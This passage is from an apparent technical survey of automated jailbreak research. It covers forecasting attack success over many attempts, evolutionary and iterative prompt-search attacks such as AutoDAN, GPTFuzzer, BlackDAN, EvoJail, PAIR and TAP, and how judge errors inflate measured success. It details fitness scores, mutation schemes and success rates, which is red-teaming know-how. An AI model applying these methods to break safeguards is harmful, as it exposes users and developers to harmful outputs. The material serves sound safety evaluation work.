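| Qwen2.5 7B, both judges must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The barrier model was the most accurate in every row. The Beta distribution did clearly better than the power law on the smaller target but no better overall on the larger one. If the exponent rises with the budget, forecasts with a fixed exponent tend to underestimate success, which could explain why the forecasts from both SABER and Hughes and colleagues were usually too low.

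Biroli also fitted the barrier model to a random half of the list of requests and used it to predict the other half. With the two stricter ways of judging, its forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.16, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the Beta distribution. With Granite Guardian on the 3B model, both forecasts were poor, off by factors of about 3 and 4, because one or two very hard requests determined the result at large budgets.

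These results don't yet make the barrier model a cheap replacement for SABER. For the forecasts in the table, Biroli fitted it to 300 responses for each of the 100 augmentations, or 30,000 responses per request, three times as many as the run it was predicting. The test therefore supports the shape of the barrier model's curve more than the claim that it saves money. The comparison may also give a different result for typos sent to a commercial model.

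The choice of forecasting method matters less when few requests are close to breaking. Biroli also tested 200 HarmBench requests on the 3B model. With HarmBench's classifier as the judge, 86 never succeeded in 1,950 attempts, and when both judges had to agree, 135 never succeeded. In both cases, all three forecasts of the failure rate were within about 10% of the true value.

### What a request with no successes reveals

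All these forecasts depend on the requests that never succeeded in the small test, which provides little information about them. The table shows what 100 failures in a row can and can't rule out.

| True $p$ | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 63% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

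After 100 attempts, a request with $p = 0.001$ is hard to distinguish from one that can never succeed, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed with the first. Finding many requests with no successes shows that low values of $p$ are common, but not how low they are.

SABER fills this gap using the shape of the Beta distribution, which allows $p$ to be very small but never exactly zero. Its forecast therefore always approaches 100% as the budget grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, perhaps because a fixed filter blocks them, so success levels off at $1-\pi$. If 30% of the requests in the earlier example are unbreakable and $\alpha$ stays at 0.4 for the rest, the forecast for 1,000 attempts falls from 84% to 66%, even though the success rate at 100 attempts is still 60%.

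A version of this extension failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it on an attack that combined several techniques. Some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and others very rarely, and a single Beta distribution could not represent both groups, even with an added share of unbreakable requests. The fitted curve didn't reproduce the success rate they had measured, so they drew no conclusions about budgets above 100. Other testers can use the same check, because a model that doesn't fit the known results gives no reason to trust its forecast.

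Leaving out the hardest requests makes the problem worse. In one of Biroli's fits to Llama 3.1 8B, 20 of 100 requests had too few successes to analyse individually. Fitting only the other 80 gave a typical $p$ of about 13%. Fitting all 100, and treating $p$ as low but unknown for requests with no successes, gave about 6%.

A tester can also make more attempts at the hard requests. Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta-binomial distribution, as SABER does, but always send the next attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the least-tested one. Their analysis of a simpler estimator suggests this helps because attempts at easy requests add almost nothing to the forecast. Extra attempts are most useful on requests with a $p$ of about $1/(2N)$, or 0.0005 for a forecast at $N = 1{,}000$.

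The combined method was more accurate than line-fitting and an older method of fitting a Beta distribution, on mathematics and programming problems as well as jailbreaks. Kazdan and colleagues could not determine how much of the gain on real data came from the uneven allocation. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret than the other two. They credit the data to Hughes and colleagues and describe the requests as coming from AdvBench, but the published Best-of-N experiment used HarmBench and stopped at the first success.

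Even the paper's reference runs of 10,000 attempts could not measure a $p$ below about one in 10,000. The paper suggests that line-fitting might be more useful to a large developer than it was in these tests, since a large developer can collect far more data, though it also needs to forecast much larger budgets.

### Forecasting rare failures across a whole deployment

A developer may also want to know whether any of the millions of different prompts that users send will produce a particular harmful response. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, approach this through each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the exact prompt produces the harmful response when sent once. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$, the chance of at least one harmful response is

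$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{m}(1-q_i).$$

The largest values often supply most of the risk, and a small test will probably miss them. Jones and colleagues found that they grow with the number of prompts in a predictable way. Let $Q(m)$ be the value that one prompt in $m$ exceeds. For large $m$,

$$-\log Q(m) \approx c\,m^{-d},$$

where $c$ and $d$ are constants estimated from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. This has the same form as Hughes and colleagues' power law, with the probability for a very dangerous prompt in place of the success rate.

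For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in $m$ has reduced $-\log Q$ by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will have a probability above 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would very probably have found nothing.

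Jones and colleagues tested the method with prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used the target's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specified harmful answer. This takes much less computation than repeated sampling, but it requires access that an ordinary attacker lacks, and it misses harmful answers with different wording.

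Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts, made from only 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasting method fitted a curve to only the most dangerous prompts, and it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

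A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 100 to 500 sampled responses per prompt, each searched for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise, but it can still help a developer distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk. Because the forecast depends on only ten prompts, a different random test set can change it considerably. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues checked was a factor of about 1,000, far short of the billions of prompts a popular model receives.

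The method also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model's responses. SABER and the method from Kazdan and colleagues don't account for adaptation either, so their forecasts may be far too low for a search that learns from each response.

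## Evolutionary search over prompts

An evolutionary search uses earlier responses by keeping a set of candidate prompts, called the population, and building new ones from the fittest. Genetic algorithms are a general optimisation method modelled on natural selection, and each round is called a generation. *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) and *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) each adapted a genetic algorithm to jailbreaking.

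### One generation, step by step

Suppose the population has four candidates, each with three parts, which could be tokens, words or whole sentences. Letters stand for the parts, and the fitness scores are invented.

| Candidate | Parts | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C | 0.2 |
| 2 | D E F | 0.5 |
| 3 | G H I | 0.1 |
| 4 | J K L | 0.4 |

To get these scores, the program sends each candidate to the target model and turns the response into a number. It then selects parents. In tournament selection, which Lapid and colleagues use, the program draws two candidates at random and keeps the fitter one. If it draws candidates 2 and 3, then 1 and 4, the parents are 2 and 4. A weak candidate can still become a parent if it is drawn with a weaker one, so the search doesn't immediately discard every candidate but the best.

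Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the ends. With a cut after the first part, D E F and J K L become D K L and J E F. Mutation then changes a part at random, for example turning J E F into J E M. Only mutation can introduce a part, such as M, that no candidate contained before.

Finally, the new candidates replace the old ones. Most programs also keep the best old candidate unchanged, which is called elitism. To fill the fourth place in this example, the program runs another tournament, between candidates 1 and 3, and mutates the winner.

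| New candidate | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| D E F | Best of the old generation | 0.5 |
| D K L | Crossover | 0.7 |
| J E M | Crossover and mutation | 0.3 |
| A N C | Mutation | 0.2 |

The best score has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 and the average from 0.3 to about 0.43. D K L scores higher than both of its parents, though J E M scores lower than either of its own. The program repeats the process from the new population until a prompt succeeds or the budget runs out.

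Elitism guarantees progress only if the scores are reliable. A prompt that succeeds once often fails when sent again, so a search that scores each prompt on one response will sometimes build on a prompt that succeeded by luck. Lapid and colleagues score each candidate on 50 randomly chosen requests because they want a single string that works on all of them, and this also reduces the noise in the scores. With 10 candidates and 100 generations, a run takes 50,000 attempts, and with 30 candidates it takes 150,000.

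### Ranking prompts that all failed

When every candidate gets the same stock refusal, tournament selection is random. Much of the design of these attacks therefore goes into finding a more informative score.

Lapid and colleagues compare the response with a wanted answer. They use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. If $u$ is the vector for the response and $v$ the vector for an answer with an affirmative opening, the fitness is their cosine similarity:

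$$\text{fitness} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Evolutionary search over prompts requires only text from the target. A hesitant refusal may score slightly higher than a flat one, so selection can favor the prompt that produced it, although the difference in score may reflect phrasing more than how close the model came to complying.

In one paper, researchers evolved strings of 20 to 60 tokens on 70% of AdvBench's instructions and tested the best on the remaining 30%. Success rose from 0.6% to about 95% on Vicuna 7B and from 16.3% to about 98% on Llama 2 7B. A simple text check counted a response as a success if it began with the expected affirmative phrase and contained none of a few stock refusals. One of the successes printed in the paper, a response to a request about poisoning, is actually pest-control advice. The results show that the strings changed how responses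 began, but the success rates overstate how often the models gave harmful help.

*GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026), a newer attack of the same type, had much less success. It evolved 10 candidate suffixes over 100 generations, trying each on 20 requests. The fitness score is the response's similarity to a wanted answer minus its similarity to a typical refusal, but any response containing a refusal phrase gets −1, so a near miss can score the same as a flat refusal. On Llama 3.2 3B, success rose from 6% without a suffix to at most about 20%. Suffixes that formed a coherent sentence reached 19.6%, against 12.0% for random tokens. The other target, Qwen2.5 3B, complied with 93% of the plain requests, which left little room for improvement. Success was judged by the same fitness score, with a threshold of 0.6, so some of the gain may come from responses that scored well without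 answering the request.

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem in AutoDAN by using token probabilities. Their fitness is the negative of GCG's loss:

$$S = \log P(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

This score can rank prompts even when all of them produce refusals. AutoDAN sets aside the top candidates, then chooses parents with probability proportional to $e^S$, the probability of the affirmative opening. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities to compute the score, so AutoDAN is not a text-only attack.

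When probabilities aren't available, the usual substitute is a graded judge, a second language model that scores each response, for example from 0 for a strict refusal to 5 for detailed harmful instructions. Graded scores let the search build on a partial answer. They help less at the start, when most responses are refusals that score 0.

### Several objectives at once

A search for harmful responses can drift towards text that is harmful but doesn't answer the request. *BlackDAN* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each candidate two scores. The first is the log-probability that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, assigns to the label "unsafe" for the response. The attacker runs the classifier and can see its probabilities, so this score varies smoothly even though the target returns only text. The second score is the cosine similarity between the request and the response.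 It would not be enough by itself, since a refusal that repeats the request could score well.

The program ranks candidates with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for balancing several objectives. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose four candidates have these invented scores:

| Candidate | Harmfulness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
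| P | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Q dominates R, but no candidate dominates P, Q or S, so these three form the Pareto front, the set of best available compromises. Among candidates of equal rank, NSGA-II selects those whose scores are farthest from their neighbours', to keep the population diverse. Crossover in BlackDAN swaps sentences between two prompts, and mutation replaces a word with a synonym.

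Wang and colleagues report that a version of BlackDAN that optimised only harmfulness succeeded on 93.1% of 520 AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B, compared with 60.7% for AutoDAN and 45.3% for GCG. It took about two minutes per request. Because this version had a single objective, the comparison doesn't test whether using several helps. In a separate test across open models, optimising both scores matched or beat optimising harmfulness alone. The judges were a check for refusal phrases and a GPT-4 grader that counted 5 out of 10 as a success.

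### From random edits to rewriting by a language model

Early methods mutated prompts at random, by swapping tokens or replacing words with synonyms. Token swaps usually produce gibberish, and synonym replacements change little. A language model can instead rewrite a whole prompt so that it differs substantially but still makes sense.

AutoDAN applied evolutionary search to jailbreak prompts in 2023. It has a language model rewrite a handwritten jailbreak many times to form the initial population, and it uses the same rewriting for mutation. The first version swaps sentences between prompts. The second also searches over individual words. It scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, averages that with the word's score from the previous round, and replaces near-synonyms in other prompts with the highest-scoring words. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the second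 version's loss kept falling after the first version's had stalled.

*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) borrows its design from software fuzzing. The program starts with a pool of human-written jailbreak templates, each with a slot for the request. At each step it picks a template, mutates it, inserts the request and queries the target. If a trained judge marks the response as a success, the program adds the new template to the pool; otherwise it discards the template. The human-written templates partly make up for the lack of a graded score, because the search starts close to prompts that have worked on some model.

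The choice of template is where GPTFuzzer learns. One option, called UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the template with the highest value of

$$\bar r + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the template's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the program has picked it, $N$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours templates that have had few chances. After 100 steps with $c = 0.5$, a template with an average reward of 0.3 from 40 picks scores 0.54, while one with 0.2 from 4 picks scores 0.88 and goes next. Yu and colleagues found that UCB was often more efficient than picking at random or in rotation, but it could settle too early on the descendants of one good template. They therefore designed a version of Monte Carlo tree search, which tracks these lines of descent as a tree, to spread the choices more widely.

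In its developers' tests, GPTFuzzer broke ChatGPT and Llama 2 in over 90% of attempts, even when it started only from templates that had failed. Its templates also transferred to models it had not searched on, with success rates of 95% on PaLM 2, 90% on Claude 2 and 61% on Bard. All of these models date from 2023.

By 2026, researchers were using language models to design attacks as well as to reword them. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoJail, in which each candidate consists of a small program that scrambles the request, a second program that restores it, and a plain-language description of the idea behind them. Random edits would usually break such code, so EvoJail has DeepSeek-V3 write each new candidate from one parent (mutation) or two (crossover). It first tells the model whether each parent did better or worse than that parent's own parents. If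 the two programs don't reverse each other, DeepSeek-V3 gets up to ten attempts to repair them.

Hong and colleagues tested EvoJail on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, running 20 rounds with a population of 10 in 18 tests of ten requests each. They optimised both the success rate and the fluency of the response, and scored the two together using hypervolume, which grows as the trade-offs an attack finds between them improve. EvoJail beat six existing attacks in 15 of the 18 tests. A fixed, human-designed attack did better in the other three, all on GPT-4.1 nano. DeepSeek-V3 also judged success, which could favour candidates that suit its own grading.

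### A mutation rate that changes during the search

Raising the mutation rate makes a search explore more and refine less. In *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) present AE-CoT, an attack on reasoning models that adjusts this rate during the search. It first rewords the request more mildly, then evolves an accompanying passage that imitates a model's reasoning. Each passage combines nine attributes, such as a scenario and a style of thinking, and each attribute has up to 50 options.

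The mutation rate $\mu$ is the chance that any one attribute changes. It starts at 0.1 and depends on whether the best fitness has improved since the last generation:

$$\mu_{k+1} = \begin{cases}\max(\mu_k-0.1,\;0.1) & \text{if it has improved,}\\ \min(\mu_k+0.1,\;0.3) & \text{if it has not.}\end{cases}$$

With nine attributes, a new candidate has on average 0.9 changes at the lowest rate and 2.7 at the highest. The population is 10. The search runs for at most three generations, so the rate can change only a couple of times.

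The main experiment used 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as a success. Five people also reviewed the responses and decided by majority vote.

| Target model | Best of six other attacks | AE-CoT | AE-CoT, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 74% | 92% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 86% | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 54% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 96% | 90% |
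| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 96% | 94% |

Each request accounts for two percentage points, so AE-CoT had a clear lead only on o1-mini and GPT-5, by nine requests on each. On the other four models, it tied the best competing method or beat it by one request.

### Whether evolution beats random search

A search that runs for more generations makes more attempts, which raises its success rate even if selection doesn't improve the prompts. To show that evolution helps, an experiment needs a control that makes the same number of attempts from the same starting prompts but ignores the scores. Neither Lapid and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report such a control.

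Li and colleagues come closest, with an ablation on o1-mini:

| Version of AE-CoT | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 90% |
| One generation only | 80% |
| No adaptive mutation rate | 60% |
| No initial rewording | 50% |

The attack achieved most of its success in a single generation, and some of the remaining 10 points must come from the extra attempts that later generations allow. The rewording, which involves no search, mattered much more. In a separate test that counted queries, the attack needed between 10 and 32 calls to the target for each of five requests. One population takes ten calls, so at least one of those successes involved little or no evolution.

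The 60% is hard to explain, because a search with only one generation cannot adapt its mutation rate either, yet it reached 80%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing the adaptive rate with a fixed one lowered the success rate by only 10 points, from 100% to 90%. Choosing the rate at random lowered it by 12 points, although the random version took an average of 562 seconds per success instead of 206. Differences of this size may be partly noise, since the full method's success rate on o3-mini was 88% in one of the paper's experiments and 100% in another.

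Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, compared different ways of making new candidates. Their system, CEMMA, attacks models that read images, keeping each image fixed and evolving the text. If no candidate in a generation succeeds, it goes back to its starting prompts instead of trying to rank refusals. Language models carry out three operations:

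- Mutation rewords a prompt.
- Crossover rewrites a failed prompt using the structure of a successful one.
- Differential evolution works out how a successful prompt differs from a failed one of the same type, then makes the same change to a third prompt.

With mutation alone, the success rate rose and then levelled off. Adding crossover made the gains faster but more erratic, adding differential evolution made them steadier, and using all three worked best. Every version used the same population size and number of generations, so this is better evidence that information from earlier prompts helps, although the comparison still lacked a version that ignored the scores.

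The starting prompts came from several published types of attack, some much stronger than others. When Shi and colleagues evolved one type by itself, its success rate stayed near its starting level, so the gains from evolution seem to have come mainly from copying the structure of strong attacks into weak ones.

Evidence from the other methods is mixed. UCB's advantage in GPTFuzzer suggests that learning which templates are productive helps. But evolution brought no steady improvement in Hughes and colleagues' audio tests, where even slight edits often made a successful recording fail.

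### Keeping an archive of different prompts

An ordinary genetic algorithm tends to fill its population with close variants of the current best prompt. That suits an attacker who needs one working prompt, but a tester wants to know how many different ways a model can fail. Quality-diversity search therefore looks for the best prompt of each of many types.

The method behind most of this work is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible solutions into a grid and keeps only the best one found so far in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (2025) sets out the algorithm:

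1. Fill some of the cells with random solutions and record their fitness.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and mutate it.
3. Measure the new solution's fitness and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the solution already there. Then return to step 2.

Suppose two prompts with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 fall in one cell, and a prompt with a score of 0.3 is alone in another. The search keeps only the best prompt of each type, so it drops the 0.7 prompt and keeps the 0.3 prompt.

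*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) applies this to jailbreaks. Its grid sorts prompts by category of risk, such as fraud or violence, and by style of attack. The program picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. The target model answers the new prompt, and a third model judges the result. If the new prompt does better than the one stored in the cell, it replaces it. A prompt that works for one category can often be a starting point for another, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) illustrates with criminal planning and cybercrime. Storing a prompt that is weak in its own cell can also help the search, because a small change may make it strong in the next.

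Developers also use such archives as training data. A model trained on only one type of successful attack may learn to refuse only that type, while examples from across the grid cover more of the ways it can fail. Samvelyan and colleagues report that training on their prompts improved resistance to unseen attacks and to further rounds of the search, without reducing the model's general abilities. They also found hundreds of effective prompts in question answering and cybersecurity.

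An archive's variety is limited by the categories in its grid, and a type of attack that nobody included won't show up as an empty cell. The share of filled cells measures how widely a model's failures are spread, while ASR@N measures how likely an attacker is to break a particular request.

### Refining prompts without a population

PAIR and TAP, two of the most widely used automated attacks, do not use a genetic algorithm. Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. An attacking language model writes a prompt, receives the target's response and a judge's feedback, and writes a revised prompt, with the conversation so far as its memory. PAIR has no crossover and no pool of competing candidates, although Anifer and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a genetic algorithm.

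TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, tries several revisions at each step and drops the unpromising ones, so its attempts form a tree. This is close to evolution with selection and mutation, and Hong and colleagues list it among the evolutionary attacks. But TAP never combines two branches, so an improvement found in one can't be used in another.

Both methods let the attacking model reason about why a prompt failed. When a refusal includes a reason, that reason may suggest what to change, even if the prompt would score 0. Genetic algorithms that make random edits can't use this information, which may be one reason newer evolutionary attacks use language models to make the edits.

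The quality of the judge's feedback may matter less than this design suggests. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran PAIR with two fixed attacking models and changed only the judge. Stronger judges were better at picking the best prompt at the end, which raised the success rate when only that prompt counted. When any of the 25 attempts could count, the success rate hardly changed. If a stronger judge's scores don't lead the attacker to write better prompts, much of PAIR's advantage may come from making many varied attempts, as in Best-of-N. The attacking model still saw the target's responses in every run, so the experiment doesn't rule out that it learned from them.

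### How the strength of the attacking model matters

When a language model writes the prompts, the attack's success depends partly on that model's ability. Shi and colleagues ran CEMMA with five models writing the new candidates, using populations of 60 for five generations. The target was Qwen-VL-Plus, and the judge was Qwen3-Max. The table shows the highest success rate each run reached on two benchmarks of harmful requests with images.

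| Model writing the prompts | SafeBench | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompts) | 38.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 75.9% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 56.9% |

Every model improved on the starting prompts, but the best model's gain on MM-SafetyBench was well over twice the worst model's. Reporting the highest rate from each run inflates the results for all five. The ranking may reflect how often each model refused as well as its ability, since models with safety training often refuse to help with attacks.

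Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned 22 open-weight models to stop refusing, then tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with one of 29 targets. For each pairing, they used the first 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and ran four attacks: PAIR, TAP, a persuasion-based method, and the multi-turn Crescendo. HarmBench's classifier, which took no part in the attacks, judged every response.

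Panfilov and colleagues measured attackers' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score, with a correlation the paper gives as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on social science questions, including psychology, than with scores on science and engineering questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on persuasion, though these correlations can't establish this.

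For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ and $t$ are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the gap is

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Success followed an S-shaped curve, high when the attacker was much more capable than the target and low when it was much less capable. The median fit across targets was

$$\log\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} \approx 1.73\,\delta-0.79,$$

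taking the most successful of the four attacks for each pairing. By this formula, an attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 65% of requests to a target that scores 40%, 31% if the target also scores 60%, and 8% if it scores 80%.

Safety training can move a model well away from this curve. All three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers left them out of the median. Later Llama models followed the general trend. The researchers link the exceptions to Llama 2's tendency to refuse some harmless requests and to signs that Llama 3 8B had been trained on attacks.

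Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast human testers' success, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. Their constants give a success rate of about 49% against a model that scores 85%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. This long extrapolation assumes that people attack in the same way as the four programs, and near the top of the exam a few points make a large difference to $\delta$. The forecast is also for 25 attempts per request, and the success rate could be much higher after thousands, even against a strong target.

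The capability gap between an attacker's model and its target can shrink even if the target stays the same, because attackers can use newly released, more capable open-weight models against systems already deployed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems after each such release.

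## How the judge and the test procedure change the measured rate

The measured success rates of Best-of-N and evolutionary search depend on the judge. The test counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it, so a judge that is accurate enough to grade one response per request can be far too inaccurate to grade a thousand responses per request.

### False positives add up

A false positive is a harmless response that the judge flags as harmful. Let $f$ be the false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that the judge flags. If a model never gives a harmful response and the judge's errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one flag, with $f$ in place of $p$:

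$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

| False-positive rate | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If $f$ is 0.1%, a test of a perfectly safe model would show the attack succeeding on about 10% of requests after 100 attempts per request, and on 63% after 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for a 1% error rate and get false successes on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts.

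Missed successes distort the measured rate much less than false positives do. A judge that misses half of all harmful responses halves the apparent $p$, so the attack seems to need twice as many attempts. For a request with $p = 0.01$, the measured chance of success in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.5%, but after 1,000 attempts it falls only from almost 100% to 99.3%. The exception is a judge that misses every harmful answer to a particular request.

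On hard requests, most of a judge's flags can be wrong even if it rarely makes mistakes. If a request has $p = 0.0001$, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, then in 10,000 attempts the model gives about one harmful response and the judge wrongly flags about ten harmless ones. The judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 8%.

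The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly over requests. If they all fall on a tenth of the requests, where the error rate is 1%, the average is still 0.1%, but the safe model's measured ASR@1,000 is about 10% instead of 63%.

Judge errors can distort comparisons between models too, even with one attempt per request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which two models each really comply with half of the requests, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured rate is 46%. They also cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, but rarely made this error on other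 models.

### A blind human audit of two judges

Biroli checked how often two automated judges agreed with a person. In a blind audit, Biroli hand-labelled 500 of the roughly 4 million responses from the 10,000-attempt run on Qwen2.5 3B and set aside 37 as uncertain.

| Automated verdict | Responses in the run | Harmful, of those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flagged it | 5,092 | 84 of 96 (88%) |
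| Only Granite Guardian flagged it, 20 hardest requests | 2,893 | 2 of 97 (2%) |
| Only Granite Guardian flagged it, other requests | 166,159 | 11 of 90 (12%) |
| Only HarmBench's classifier flagged it | 6,118 | 61 of 84 (73%) |
| Neither flagged it | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 (3%) |

After weighting for group size, Biroli estimated that 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's were correct. But the HarmBench classifier flagged only 30% of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, while Granite Guardian flagged 85%.

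Granite Guardian flagged at least one response to every request, for a success rate of 100%. The rate falls to 90% if both judges must flag the same response. False flags inflated the rate most on the 20 hardest requests, where there were few real successes. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged about 1.4% of responses to those requests, so 100 attempts at one of them would produce at least one false success about three times in four.

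If 3% of the unflagged responses were harmful, as estimated in the last row of the table, the judges missed more than 100,000 harmful responses, about four times as many as they caught between them. That estimate is very rough because it rests on three labels, but even at 1%, the low end of its confidence interval, the judges would have missed more than they caught. Biroli also counted partial and degraded content as harmful, and cut every response off at 96 tokens. A tester who wanted only complete, useful answers would have found fewer.

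### When a search selects for the judge's mistakes

An evolutionary search chooses parents by their scores, so a judge's mistakes can also shape later prompts. Suppose a search scores 1,000 candidates, only one of which has produced a harmful answer, and the judge flags that one but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. About ten of the eleven flagged candidates are mistakes. If they share a feature that misleads the judge, such as a confident opening, selection will spread that feature through the population, and scores will rise without any increase in harmful content.

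*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a program tried to improve an agent's prompt by mutating it and keeping the versions that a judge scored highly. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the agent's explanations, so the program ended up with a prompt that raised the scores by wrapping every explanation in meaningless boilerplate full of those words.

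*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for similar effects in jailbreaks. The researchers ran five attacks, including Best-of-N, on four open-weight models and had people label 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged. The paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so about 22% of the flags were correct. The paper swaps the percentages printed beside those two counts. In the paper's highlighted example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before correcting for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

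The correction multiplies the success rate by the judge's precision. This suits a test that stops at the first flagged response, but it can lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful.

People's harmfulness ratings also stayed roughly flat as the attacks were optimised, including one that used a judge's score directly. This is only weak evidence that the attacks were exploiting the judge, because all the labelled responses had already passed one judge, which removed most refusals. An attack may make such responses more common without making each one more harmful. The same selection limits the claim in the paper's title. Four other judges did little better than chance on these responses, but the sample left out the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and make up most of the responses in a repeated attack.

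### A non-refusal is not always a useful answer

Judges also differ in what they are trying to detect. The simplest check searches for stock refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success, including gibberish. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that an attacker wants useful information, and they built a graded judge to measure it. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ for the two ratings, the score is

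$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, and a perfect one scores 1.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges' scores on 1,361 responses with the median rating from five people. The table shows how far each judge's average score was above or below the human average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

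| Judge | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Matching refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 |
| The judge used in PAIR | +0.15 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |

A small average difference doesn't mean that a judge is right about each response, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

Part of the gap between non-refusal and usefulness comes from the jailbreaks themselves. Souly and colleagues applied 37 of them to Dolphin, a model trained to comply with everything, so any drop in score had to come from worse answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers. Still, although no single jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on GPT-4o, taking the best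 answer to each request from all 37 gave an average of 0.95. This selection used the judge's own scores, so the judge's errors probably raised the 0.95 somewhat.

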